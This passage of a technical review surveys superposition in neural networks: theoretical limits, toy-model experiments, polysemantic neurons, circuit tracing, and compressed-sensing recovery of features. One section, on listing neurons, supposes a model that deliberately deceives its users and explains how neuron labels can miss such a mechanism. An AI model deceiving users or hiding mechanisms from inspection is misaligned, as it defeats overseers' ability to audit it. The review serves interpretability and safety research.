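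This limit applies to a network flexible enough for any task in the family, and a network specialised for one function may need far fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues' layer, for example, makes about n²/2 ANDs readable with roughly √n neurons, so the number of outputs grows as the fourth power of the number of neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the limit because computing the ANDs of all pairs is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

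Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to their limit. In the basic version, each output has its own random group of neurons, which receives the two features that output depends on. The neurons add the two values, subtract 1 and apply ReLU. The network then averages over the group and rounds away the interference from overlapping groups. Features that take part in many ANDs need a different arrangement. For N outputs, the network needs on the order of √N log N neurons, or about 20,000 for a million outputs if we ignore the constant factor. Its answers are exact when at most two features are active, but the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the number of active features.

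The result implies that a network that can store a vast number of features doesn't necessarily simulate that many neurons. Within these families of tasks, the number of weights limits how many features a network can compute. The theorem doesn't cover the continuous values and less extreme sparsity found in real networks.

### Whether training finds shared computation

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Adler and Shavit's construction groups neurons by output, and they report that a later study found this kind of grouping in small networks after ordinary training. *Compressed Computation* (2025) examines networks trained to compute all pairwise ANDs and finds dense circuits, unlike the sparse connections in Hänni and colleagues' construction.

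A longer dispute concerns a network from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built to test a method for splitting a network's weights into components. The network had 100 input features, 50 ReLU neurons and a 1,000-dimensional residual stream in which each feature had a fixed random direction. For each feature value x, it had to output x + ReLU(x). The residual stream already carried x, so it seemed that the neurons only had to compute the 100 ReLUs.

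A network that used each neuron for only one feature could compute 50 of the 100 ReLUs perfectly and ignore the others. Its mean squared error on an ignored feature, when that feature is active, is the average of ReLU(x)² for x between −1 and 1, which is 1/6. Averaged over all 100 features, the error is 0.0833. The trained network had a lower error, so it seemed to compute more than 50 ReLUs with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that this might differ from computation in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than they expected.

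Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual stream. The 100 random directions were only nearly perpendicular, so the copy of each feature in the stream contained small amounts of the others. The neurons therefore had to learn ReLU(**x**) + M**x**, where the matrix M corrects this mixing. When the researchers set M to zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing returned to that level as soon as they removed the mixing and continued training. The advantage increased with the amount of mixing, up to a point.

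These tests are strong evidence that the lower error did not come from computing 100 ReLUs. It is less clear how the network benefits from M. Bhagat and colleagues derived a solution from M alone that beat the baseline but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues note that the published curves come from single runs without error bars.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then found a version that does appear to share computation. They removed the residual connection, so the target was ReLU(**x**). With squared error as the loss, the network still learned half the features and ignored the rest, but with the fourth power of the error it learned all 100 about equally well.

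The exponent applied to the errors affects how strongly the loss favours spreading them across features. If two features have errors of 1 and 0, the squares add up to 1. If both have errors of 0.7, the squares add up to 0.98, which is almost the same. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.48 respectively, which clearly favours spreading the error. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

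They also worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature has large positive weights to between five and seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron is shared by 10 to 12 features. To test whether these sets of neurons identify the features, they moved the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tried, the strongest output then belonged to the second feature. They also replaced all the weights with a formula that uses only the list of each feature's neurons and three numbers. This raised the loss by 13%, whereas computing half the features exactly gives a loss 28 times that of the trained network. However, the outputs are systematically too small, and some of the variation in the weights remains unexplained.

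The result resembles Hänni and colleagues' random subsets, although the task is different and the network has only one layer. It is good evidence that training can find shared computation, but the failure with squared error shows that a shortage of neurons isn't enough to produce it. Elhage and colleagues did see sharing with squared error, but their network had a final ReLU to remove negative interference, and its features differed in importance. Language models are instead trained to assign high probability to the next piece of text, and these experiments don't show whether that objective favours sharing.

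### Readable but unused

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide ReLU layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases can make ANDs readable without any training. To read the AND of two features, one adds the activations of neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts those where the signs differ.

If the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and only one of the two features is active, neurons in both groups have an average activation of about 0.40, so the difference between the groups is about zero. If both features are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, giving an average of about 0.80, while weights of opposite signs partly cancel, giving about 0.33. Scaling the difference gives a reading near 1 when both features are active and near 0 otherwise. Other active features add noise, which shrinks as the layer gets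 wider.

An interpreter who can read "French and recipe" from a layer therefore hasn't shown that the network learned or uses that combination. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why researchers have been able to read the exclusive-or (one or the other, but not both) of arbitrary pairs of properties from language models. For features that are 0 or 1, the exclusive-or equals x₁ + x₂ − 2 × AND, so it is readable whenever the two features and their AND are. Counting every readable AND of two features as a simulated neuron would add 499,500 neurons to a layer with 1,000 features, even if no later layer responded to any of them. To find the ones the network uses, an interpreter has to change their values and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

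## Whether trained networks use superposition

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial data use superposition. Researchers have often cited polysemantic neurons as evidence that larger networks trained on text or images use it too. A layer with more features than neurons must contain polysemantic neurons, but these can also arise for other reasons.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

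The example of two perpendicular features rotated by 45 degrees already showed that neurons can be mixed without superposition. If the directions start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), they become about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the activations are

first neuron = 0.71 × (x₁ − x₂), second neuron = 0.71 × (x₁ + x₂).

Reading along each rotated direction still gives the exact value of its feature. Rotation has the same effect at any width. For example, a random rotation of 1,000 perpendicular features spreads each one over 1,000 neurons, so no neuron represents a single feature, even though the layer has only as many features as dimensions.

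This can't happen in quite the same way directly after a ReLU, where activations are never negative. If each feature can be active while all the others are at zero, its direction has no negative entries. Two such directions are perpendicular only if no neuron has a nonzero entry in both. Mixed neurons in such a layer therefore imply overlapping directions, but as the French and recipe example showed, they don't imply more features than neurons.

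Some computations also require mixing. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network that multiplies two numbers. It can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

and approximate the two squares with ReLU neurons. Each neuron then depends on both x and y, even though the problem has only two dimensions. The post's author nevertheless expects superposition to cause a substantial fraction of the mixing in practice, and admits to having no concrete demonstration of another cause in a real model.

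Mixing can also arise by chance, which Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. They trained a toy network similar to that of Elhage and colleagues, but with at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on the absolute size of the activations. The penalty shrinks all weights at the same rate, while the benefit of representing a feature makes large weights grow faster than small ones. The neuron that starts with the largest weight for a feature therefore tends to become the only one that represents it. Sometimes the same neuron has the largest weight for two features. If the two weights have opposite signs, the output ReLU removes the interference, and the neuron continues to represent both.

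*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, estimates how often this happens. In a layer of m neurons, two features start with the same leading neuron with probability 1/m, and half of these pairs have opposite signs. Since n features form about n²/2 pairs, roughly n²/(4m) neurons end up shared. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and still about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths agreed fairly well. The two features that share a neuron have opposite directions, like the two features stored in one number, but here the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

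The training data contained only one feature at a time, so sharing a neuron never hurt the network's performance. A commenter on the report predicted that mixing would decrease sharply, perhaps to zero, if features could occur together. One of the researchers agreed that the result depends on this assumption, but thought it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together. The penalty on activations is also uncommon in ordinary training. The report does not establish how much of the mixing in real networks is incidental, and according to Shi and colleagues, no one has yet measured how much each possible cause contributes in trained models.

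Ambiguous words can also inflate counts of polysemantic neurons. A neuron that fires for both river banks and lending banks may only be detecting the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 ambiguous words in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, neuron activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. When they corrected for word detectors in GPT-2, about 10% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic lost that label. They consider this a conservative estimate, but it still leaves most of the flagged neurons unexplained by word detection.

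### Compound words

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) presented early evidence of superposition in language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained sparse probes, linear classifiers that may use only a few neurons, to detect over 100 properties of the input text in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Comparing probes limited to one neuron with probes allowed more shows whether a small group of neurons detects a property better than the best single neuron.

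In the early layers, the researchers found neurons that each responded to many unrelated short phrases. For example, the neurons that respond to "social security" also respond to other phrases, but a weighted sum of several of these neurons' activations can pick out "social security".

Compound words are good candidates for superposition. A model has to treat "security" differently after "social" than after "airport", and there are far more such phrases than neurons. Only one two-word phrase can end at each position in a text, so no two of these features are active at once. By contrast, a feature such as "this is Python code" stays active for a whole file, alongside many others. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed dedicated to features of this kind, mostly in the middle layers, though they warn that current methods cannot prove that a neuron is monosemantic.

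Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the large weights and negative biases that go with superposition in toy models. Based on this pattern, they suggest that the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. This evidence is indirect because it depends on the assumption that these weights and biases indicate superposition in a language model as they do in a toy model.

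The probe results can be ambiguous. If a probe finds every politician's name but also gives many false alarms, the neurons it uses may be polysemantic, or they may detect political content in general. The small number of properties is a bigger limitation, because the largest model has 16,384 neurons in each MLP layer, enough to give every property in the study its own neuron many times over. The study provides good examples of features that share neurons, but it doesn't show that a layer has more readable features than neurons.

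### Loss and width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for signs of superposition in how language models improve as they get wider. They began with toy networks that had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. The i-th most common feature appeared with probability proportional to 1/i^α. They controlled how much the features shared dimensions by adjusting weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. When set to a negative value, it instead pushes the length of each direction towards 1.

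With little sharing, a network stores only the most common features. Its loss depends on the total frequency of the features it drops, and in the ideal case falls as 1/m^(α − 1) if α is greater than 1. With strong sharing, the network represents nearly all the features, and the loss comes from interference between them. Their squared overlaps average about 1/m, so the loss falls roughly as 1/m unless some features are much more common than others.

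For language, where α is close to 1, these predictions differ widely. Suppose a language model uses 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) and α is exactly 1. If a model of width m represented only the m most common tokens, its loss would be roughly proportional to ln(50,000/m). Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would then reduce the loss by only 18%, compared with 50% under strong superposition.

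Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, where m is the model's width and the exponent has an uncertainty of 0.04. Doubling the width would thus reduce that part of the loss by about 47%, close to the prediction for strong superposition.

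This is suggestive, but wider models usually have more layers too, so width may not be the only cause of the improvement. The analysis also treats tokens as the features and measures overlap only in the output head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. Overlap is unavoidable there because more than 50,000 token directions have to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap in the head was about 1/m, but random directions would give the same average.

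Shi and colleagues point out that the study did not measure the intermediate layers, where most of the features relevant to interpretability would be. They propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics. This test would be more informative than a matching exponent.

### A forecaster that doesn't need it

If superposition is a response to having too many features, a network with a simple enough task should not need it. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, examined a transformer that forecasts time series such as electricity use, road traffic and weather. The model was a one-layer version of PatchTST with 32 to 256 MLP neurons. It closely matched the published three-layer version on weather and electricity, but did somewhat worse on other data, including traffic.

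Yıldırım trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. The number of units in each dictionary, called latents, was half, equal to, or four times the number of neurons in the layer. Yıldırım then replaced the layer's activations with the rebuilt ones and measured the forecasting error. If the layer used many more features than it had neurons, the largest dictionary should have preserved the forecasts much better than the smallest, but the average difference between them was only 0.214%.

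This comparison is informative only where the forecasts depend on the layer. On one benchmark, removing the MLP's contribution changed the error by less than 1% at three of the four forecasting distances, so even a poor dictionary would have had little effect there. The short-range electricity forecasts are a better test, because removing the MLP's contribution raised their error by 131%. Rebuilding the activations of its 256 neurons from 128 latents, with two or three active at a time on average, raised the error by 3.3%, compared with 2.9% for 1,024 latents. For this task, the layer does seem to need fewer features than it has neurons.

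Two further tests were less conclusive. In the largest dictionaries, over 60% of the latents were never active on some traffic forecasts, but fewer than 7% were unused on most benchmarks. Making the ten most active latents five times stronger barely changed the forecasts, which could mean that the network is robust to such changes or that the latents are not units it uses.

Yıldırım claims only that competitive forecasting on these benchmarks doesn't require superposition. The study covered one type of layer in small models, with one training run per configuration. Training the dictionaries differently might have revealed more structure. The result fits the theory and gives little reason to doubt superposition in language models, because language involves far more distinct properties than these time series.

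### Counting the features in a layer

Researchers have trained dictionaries with millions of latents for layers with a few thousand dimensions. They choose the number of latents before training, so it does not measure how many features the model has.

The number of latents in a dictionary may not match the number of features in the layer. Suppose a layer has ten neurons and ten perpendicular features, each either 0 or 1. A dictionary with 1,023 latents, one for every possible combination of active features, can rebuild every activation vector exactly with at most one latent active. The dictionary has about a hundred times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, but the layer contains no superposition. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a dictionary can cover the circle with seven directions or seven hundred. A dictionary can also be too small and miss features that the network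 uses.

Shi and colleagues propose a better measure, the packing degree. This is the largest number of features in superposition that a single readout can recover to within a chosen tolerance, divided by the width of the layer. It is 2 for the two rare features stored in one number, whereas perpendicular directions allow at most one readable feature per dimension. To show a packing degree above 1 in one of GPT-2's MLP layers, which have 3,072 neurons each, researchers would have to read more than 3,072 features from the layer's activations.

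The features would need labels that don't come from the activations, and would have to be sufficiently independent. If 5,000 features were weighted sums of the same 100, for example, a layer could represent them all in 100 dimensions.

The readout also needs a nonlinearity, such as a ReLU. A result in Shi and colleagues' survey implies that if the features are uncorrelated, their R² scores under a linear readout add up to at most m, the number of neurons. With twice as many features as neurons, the average score could therefore not exceed 0.5, however well the network stored them. But the readout must not be too powerful, because a large enough readout network might reconstruct the original text from the activations and compute the properties from that text.

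None of the experiments above measures this. Compound words would be a good start, since a program can label thousands of them automatically. But "social security" is also the AND of two neighbouring words, and Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights can make ANDs readable. Researchers would therefore need to run the same test on an untrained copy of the model. They would also need to change the activations from the pattern for one phrase to the pattern for another, and check that the model continues the text as it would after the second phrase. If this worked for more independent phrases than the layer has neurons, it would be strong evidence that the model stores and uses more features than the layer has dimensions.

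## Why inspecting neurons is not enough

An interpreter can label every neuron in a layer and still miss some of the features the layer represents. Two neurons and three features are enough to show how. Take the directions

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.707, 0.707),

each of length 1, and let each feature have any strength between 0 and 1. The first neuron responds to A and C, and the second to B and C.

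| Active features | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A at 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 |
| C at 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| A and B, both at 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

An activation of 0.707 on the first neuron fits all three rows. Looking at the second neuron as well can rule out A alone, but the pair (0.707, 0.707) still fits both C alone and A together with B.

### The argument and its premises

The general argument against reading neurons one at a time has four steps:

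1. To explain a network's behaviour, an interpreter needs to know which features are present.
2. Many feature directions in trained networks don't lie along the axis of a single neuron.
3. One neuron's activation therefore fits several combinations of features. If there are more features than neurons, the whole activation vector can fit several too.
4. A list of neuron labels can therefore omit features that the network uses.

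A network's neurons and weights completely determine its output, but nobody can follow billions of multiplications. A useful explanation therefore has to name the features, or properties of the input, that led to the output. How well neurons correspond to those features is an empirical question.

A neuron can respond to several features without superposition, so the case against inspecting single neurons holds even if nobody has yet counted more readable features than neurons in a layer of a language model. Such a count matters only for the further claim that the whole activation vector is ambiguous.

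The interpreter sees the same two numbers as the next layer, so any distinction the network makes between C alone and A with B is available to the interpreter too. If few features are active at once, C alone is the more likely reading. But to conclude this, the interpreter needs the values of both neurons and the directions of all three features, and neuron labels don't provide those directions.

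Finally, the labels "A or C" and "B or C" would be accurate and complete, but writing them would require knowing everything that activates each neuron, even weakly. In practice, labels usually come from the inputs that activate a neuron most.

### Labels from the strongest examples

Suppose A is active on 1% of inputs and C, independently, on 10%. On 100,000 inputs, the first neuron fires about 10,900 times, and about 9,900 of those inputs don't contain A. But C alone never raises the activation above 0.707, so every input above that level contains A. Someone who looks at the 20 inputs with the highest activations will label the neuron "A", which is the wrong explanation for 91% of its activations.

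Neurons in language models show a similar pattern. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with the units of transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for a layer, trained to imitate its output. The paper scores each unit by how distinctive its activating examples are. With only the examples that activated each unit most strongly, neurons in the language model Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder units. With examples from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder units' scores did.

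They also looked for units that detect 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons scored well, averaging 0.988 on a measure of how often a detector ranks a passage with the phrase above one without it. The researchers then checked the passage that activated each selected unit most. For 75.6% of the phrases, the transcoder unit fired on the target phrase in that passage, while the neuron did so for almost none.

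The two results are compatible because the phrases are rare. A detector with a score of 0.988 ranks about 1.2% of the other passages above a typical passage with the phrase, or 12,000 in every million. The neuron's activation contains information about the phrase, but an interpreter who reads only the strongest examples will probably never see the phrase.

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can also suggest a meaning the neuron doesn't have. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021) studied BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They called these numbers neurons and collected the ten sentences with the highest value for each neuron they examined. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top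 sentences began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
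| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

On average, the patterns covered about as many of the ten sentences for neurons (6.8) as for random directions (6.9). Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four text collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to come from the same cluster and have something in common. Each text collection also occupies its own region, so the furthest cluster differs between collections. The researchers name annotator error as a third cause.

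The study is weaker evidence about MLP neurons, because its "neurons" are entries of BERT's final output rather than activations straight after a nonlinearity. If those axes are close to arbitrary, random directions should show clear patterns as often as the neurons do. The high rate for random directions is still a problem for anyone who labels units from their top examples, because a clear pattern in ten sentences is weak evidence that the network uses that direction. Checking the label on other kinds of text, as the researchers recommend, would have exposed the mistake with neuron 221.

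### Removing a concept by removing a neuron

If a neuron stood for one concept, setting its activation to zero would remove that concept and nothing else. In the example with three features, setting the first neuron to zero removes A, but it also changes C from (0.707, 0.707) to (0, 0.707), which is the activation vector for B at a strength of 0.707. Later layers would then respond as if the input contained B. Removing C by this method requires setting both neurons to zero, which also removes A and B.

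The opposite problem occurs when several neurons carry the same information. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to find neurons for French text in the Pythia models, and also removed such neurons. Shi and colleagues report that removing one raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can therefore be a good detector of French without mattering much to how the model handles it.

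In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to remove a concept from a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. They trained it on male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender alone. When they tested it on men and women in both professions, its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 24.4%.

They then identified 67 sparse autoencoder latents that contributed to the classifier's predictions. A person read the examples for each latent and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, which raised accuracy on the worst group to 76.0%. The researchers abandoned this procedure for neurons because almost none of the neurons were interpretable. Instead, they used data with gender labels to choose the 55 neurons that contributed most to detecting gender. Switching these off raised worst-group accuracy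 to only 41.5%, compared with 62.9% for 55 latents chosen in the same way.

This comparison is not decisive. Shi and colleagues point out that Marks and colleagues set the latents to zero but the neurons to their average values, and that better neuron-based explanations may exist. Marks and colleagues also use "neuron" for any axis of an activation space, even when no nonlinearity precedes it, so many of their neurons may be arbitrary axes. There is no reason to expect an arbitrary axis to carry a single concept.

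### Listing neurons to list features

An interpreter who mislabels a neuron, or removes too much along with it, can discover the error by further testing. An incomplete list of features is harder to notice and matters more for safety. For example, Elhage and colleagues would like to be able to show that a model will never deliberately deceive its users. Failing to find a mechanism for deception would not show this unless the search covered every place the mechanism could be.

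If every feature had its own neuron, an interpreter could label every neuron and know that no features were left. With superposition, an interpreter who has labeled every neuron may still have missed some features. In the three-feature example, the labels "A" and "B" cover both neurons and fit their strongest activations, but C has no label. If C were part of a harmful mechanism, the interpreter would wrongly report that the layer contained nothing suspicious.

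Features in superposition are not all perpendicular, so removing one feature's direction also damages the features that remain. This is a problem for methods that look for directions instead of neurons and remove each one after finding it to make the rest easier to see. Such methods are similar to the Gram–Schmidt process in linear algebra, which builds a set of perpendicular directions one at a time, and they work when the features are already perpendicular.

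If the interpreter finds A first and removes everything along its direction, B is still (0, 1), but C becomes (0, 0.707), which points the same way as B. Removing that direction too leaves nothing, so the interpreter counts only two features. It also counts only two if it starts with C, because A becomes (0.5, −0.5) and B becomes (−0.5, 0.5). These lie on one line and cancel when A and B are equally active. In general, each removal uses up one dimension, so the process ends after at most m steps, however many features the layer has.

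Subtracting only A's true contribution would leave B and C intact. But the interpreter would have to know how strongly A is active, and reading along A's direction gives 0.707 even when only C is active. To estimate one feature's activity correctly, the interpreter has to account for the others, including any not yet found.

Another shortcut is to study a narrow set of inputs, where the few features that occur may be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues saw such arrangements in their toy models, but they consider this approach insufficient for safety. A safety guarantee has to hold for all inputs, including kinds the interpreter didn't study.

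The researchers also acknowledge that even a complete list of features would not prove that a model is safe. A model that understands the world needs to represent deception, if only to follow a story about a liar, so the existence of such a feature isn't alarming. It would be more useful to show that no deception feature takes part in certain computations, but this requires knowing how the features are connected as well as what they are.

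Some safety work doesn't need a complete list of the model's features. To monitor a model for one known concept, researchers can collect labelled examples and train a probe, regardless of what individual neurons represent. The list is for finding problems that nobody has thought to look for, which Elhage and colleagues call "unknown unknowns".

### Neurons as units for tracing a behaviour

Much of this criticism does not apply when an interpreter only tries to find which neurons produce a particular behaviour, rather than what every neuron means. The result is a circuit, a small set of units and connections that accounts for the behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether neurons or latents give smaller circuits, and the evidence has changed considerably since 2024.

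Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They measured a circuit by replacing every unit outside it with its average value and calculating

faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (full model's score − baseline),

where the score measures the preference for one verb form over the other, and the baseline is the score when every unit has its average value. A perfect circuit scores 1. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it.

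The error terms make this comparison uneven. A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds the activation vector perfectly, and in this study it missed between 1% and 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues added the missing part back to the circuit as extra units. Each is a whole vector rather than a single number, and nobody knows what it represents. They acknowledge that these units "cannot be fairly compared to neurons". When they removed the error terms in the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed. The short circuit therefore works partly because of components that it doesn't explain. The circuit they examined in detail, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 units and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

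*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, with two changes. The first was to measure neurons immediately after the nonlinearity. Earlier work had used the MLP's output, whose axes are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

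The researchers also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from one value to another and averages its influence on the output along the way. These estimates can be noisy in deep networks. The researchers instead used RelP, which temporarily treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers, so that a single backward pass gives the influence of every neuron. They still tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

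With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them almost eliminated the behaviour. This neuron circuit did about as well as circuits made of latents from the same model, and had no error terms. The 200 neurons are a tiny fraction of the roughly 460,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, although the count of 200 treats the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units.

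Some of these neurons also have understandable roles. The model has to link Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons for this question and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model output the capitals of other states. Turning down a single neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model output the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

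These results undermine the claim that neurons are useless for tracing behaviour. They also suggest that much of the gap in the 2024 comparison came from using the wrong axes and a noisy estimate of importance, though the two studies used different models. However, a circuit can be small even if its neurons each have several meanings. All the sentences in the agreement test follow a few templates, so most features never appear in them. If C never occurs in the test sentences, the first neuron in the three-feature example detects A perfectly in them.

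The neurons in the agreement circuit seem to have other functions too. According to its automatic description, one neuron that responds to the subject fires positively for chemical production processes and negatively for French verb forms such as "pourrait" ("could"). Such labels don't explain how the neuron helps an English verb agree with its subject. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

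Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison suggests that whether inspecting neurons is enough depends on the layer. They looked for transcoder units whose input and output weights both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of several models, such units account for about half or more of all activations, so the transcoder has largely reproduced the neurons. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, there are almost none. When they replaced MLPs with their most active neurons and a trained linear correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders. The neurons performed badly without the correction.

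Neurons are therefore a reasonable first choice for tracing a known behaviour, especially in late layers. They need no extra training, and together they cover all of the MLP's computation. But circuit tracing has to start from a behaviour, so it can't rule out a harmful mechanism that nobody has observed. Marks and colleagues partly avoided this problem by automatically grouping text into thousands of behaviours and finding a circuit for each. However, a mechanism that is never active in that text would not appear in any of those circuits.

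### Three responses

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition. One is to train networks that don't have it. In toy models, this only requires adding a penalty on the absolute size of the hidden activations to the loss, which makes the network drop its less important features instead of representing them in superposition. (Lecomte and colleagues later showed that two features can still share a neuron under such a penalty.) The network also performs worse. Language models store information about many people whose names each make up less than one in a million tokens, and giving each person a neuron would require a much larger network.

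The penalty for avoiding superposition might be smaller if extra neurons took little compute to run. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and uses only a few blocks on each input, so neurons for German text need not run on French text. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's phrase test offers some support. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, neurons matched the target phrase in 20.1% of cases, compared with almost none in ordinary models. It is unclear how much of this comes from the division into blocks and how much from having more neurons.

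A second response is to train the network as usual and find the feature directions afterwards. This doesn't affect the model's performance, but researchers have to search for an unknown number of directions in a network that wasn't designed to make them easy to find.

The third is to combine the two, by reducing superposition during training and then searching for the remaining overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues argue that a small reduction should barely increase the loss. If the trained network has the amount of superposition that minimises the loss, the loss curve is flat at that point, and near it the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance. A reduction one tenth as large would then increase the loss by only about one hundredth as much. This argument doesn't establish how much easier a small reduction would make the search.

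## What could be recovered in principle

To read features out of superposition, an interpreter has to know their directions and then work out from each activation vector which features are present and how strongly. Shi and colleagues treat these as separate problems, because someone who could read every value given the directions might still be unable to find the directions from activations alone. Reading the values is the easier problem, so we first assume the directions are known.

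### Choosing the smallest explanation

In the example with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.707, 0.707), the activation vector (0.707, 0.707) could come from C alone or from A and B together. Projecting it onto each direction doesn't show which, because this gives 0.707 for A, 0.707 for B and 1 for C, and three features with those values would add up to a vector twice as long.

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, deals with recovering a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Its standard method, basis pursuit, considers every set of feature values that reproduces the activation vector exactly and picks the one with the smallest sum:

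minimise |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ| subject to x₁**d**₁ + x₂**d**₂ + … + xₙ**d**ₙ = **a**.

The sum is 1 for C alone and 0.707 + 0.707 = 1.414 for A with B. Mixtures of the two explanations fall in between, so the method picks C.

We can think of the sum as the length of a walk from the origin to the activation vector, with steps only along feature directions. The walk along C is straight, while the walk along A and B turns a corner. No walk is shorter than the straight line, so when only one feature is active, basis pursuit always finds it, provided no other feature has the same direction.

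The number of active features is a more direct measure of sparsity, but minimising it can mean trying combinations one by one. With a million features and ten active, there are about 3 × 10⁵³ combinations. Computers can minimise the sum efficiently.

If A and B were both present at 0.707 instead, the method would still report C, which would be wrong. No decoder could get both inputs right, because they produce the same activation vector. C is still the more likely explanation when features are rare. If each feature is active independently with p = 0.01, C alone is 99 times as common as A and B without C.

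This assumption is less reliable when the strengths differ. If A is 1 and B is 0.2, the activation vector is (1, 0.2), and basis pursuit returns A at 0.8 with C at 0.28, because their total strength is 1.08 rather than 1.2. Both explanations use two features, so neither is sparser. With these directions, two dimensions are too few to recover two active features. The three directions at 120 degrees do better in the same plane, as the colour example showed.

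### How wide the layer must be

Basis pursuit can recover the active features exactly if the layer is wide enough. Garg and colleagues recount that when at most k of n features are active at once, a width on the order of k log(n/k) is enough to recover every such combination, if the features' directions are suitable. Random directions usually are.

The directions need a property called restricted isometry. In a version that Vompa cites, the squared length of the activation vector must stay within about 41% of the sum of the squared feature values, for every combination of up to 2k features. The condition covers 2k features because it must rule out two different combinations of k features producing the same vector. If they did, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k features that adds up to zero. A, B and C fail the condition for k = 2, because A + B − 1.414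 × C = (0, 0). When the condition holds, a little noise in the activations causes only a correspondingly small error in the recovered feature values.

A linear readout, which uses one fixed weighted sum per feature, needs a wider layer to handle every combination of active features. In the worst case, all k active features push a reading in the same direction, so each overlap must be smaller than ε/k to keep the error below ε. The width needed for random directions grows with the inverse square of the allowed overlap, which gives a width of k² log n/ε².

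Garg and colleagues also prove that most of this extra width is necessary, whatever directions and weights are chosen. If the layer is too narrow, any large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. There are then so many such pairs that at least 2k features interfere this strongly with the reading of some single feature. For at least k of them, the interference has the same sign, so the error exceeds ε when those k are active together.

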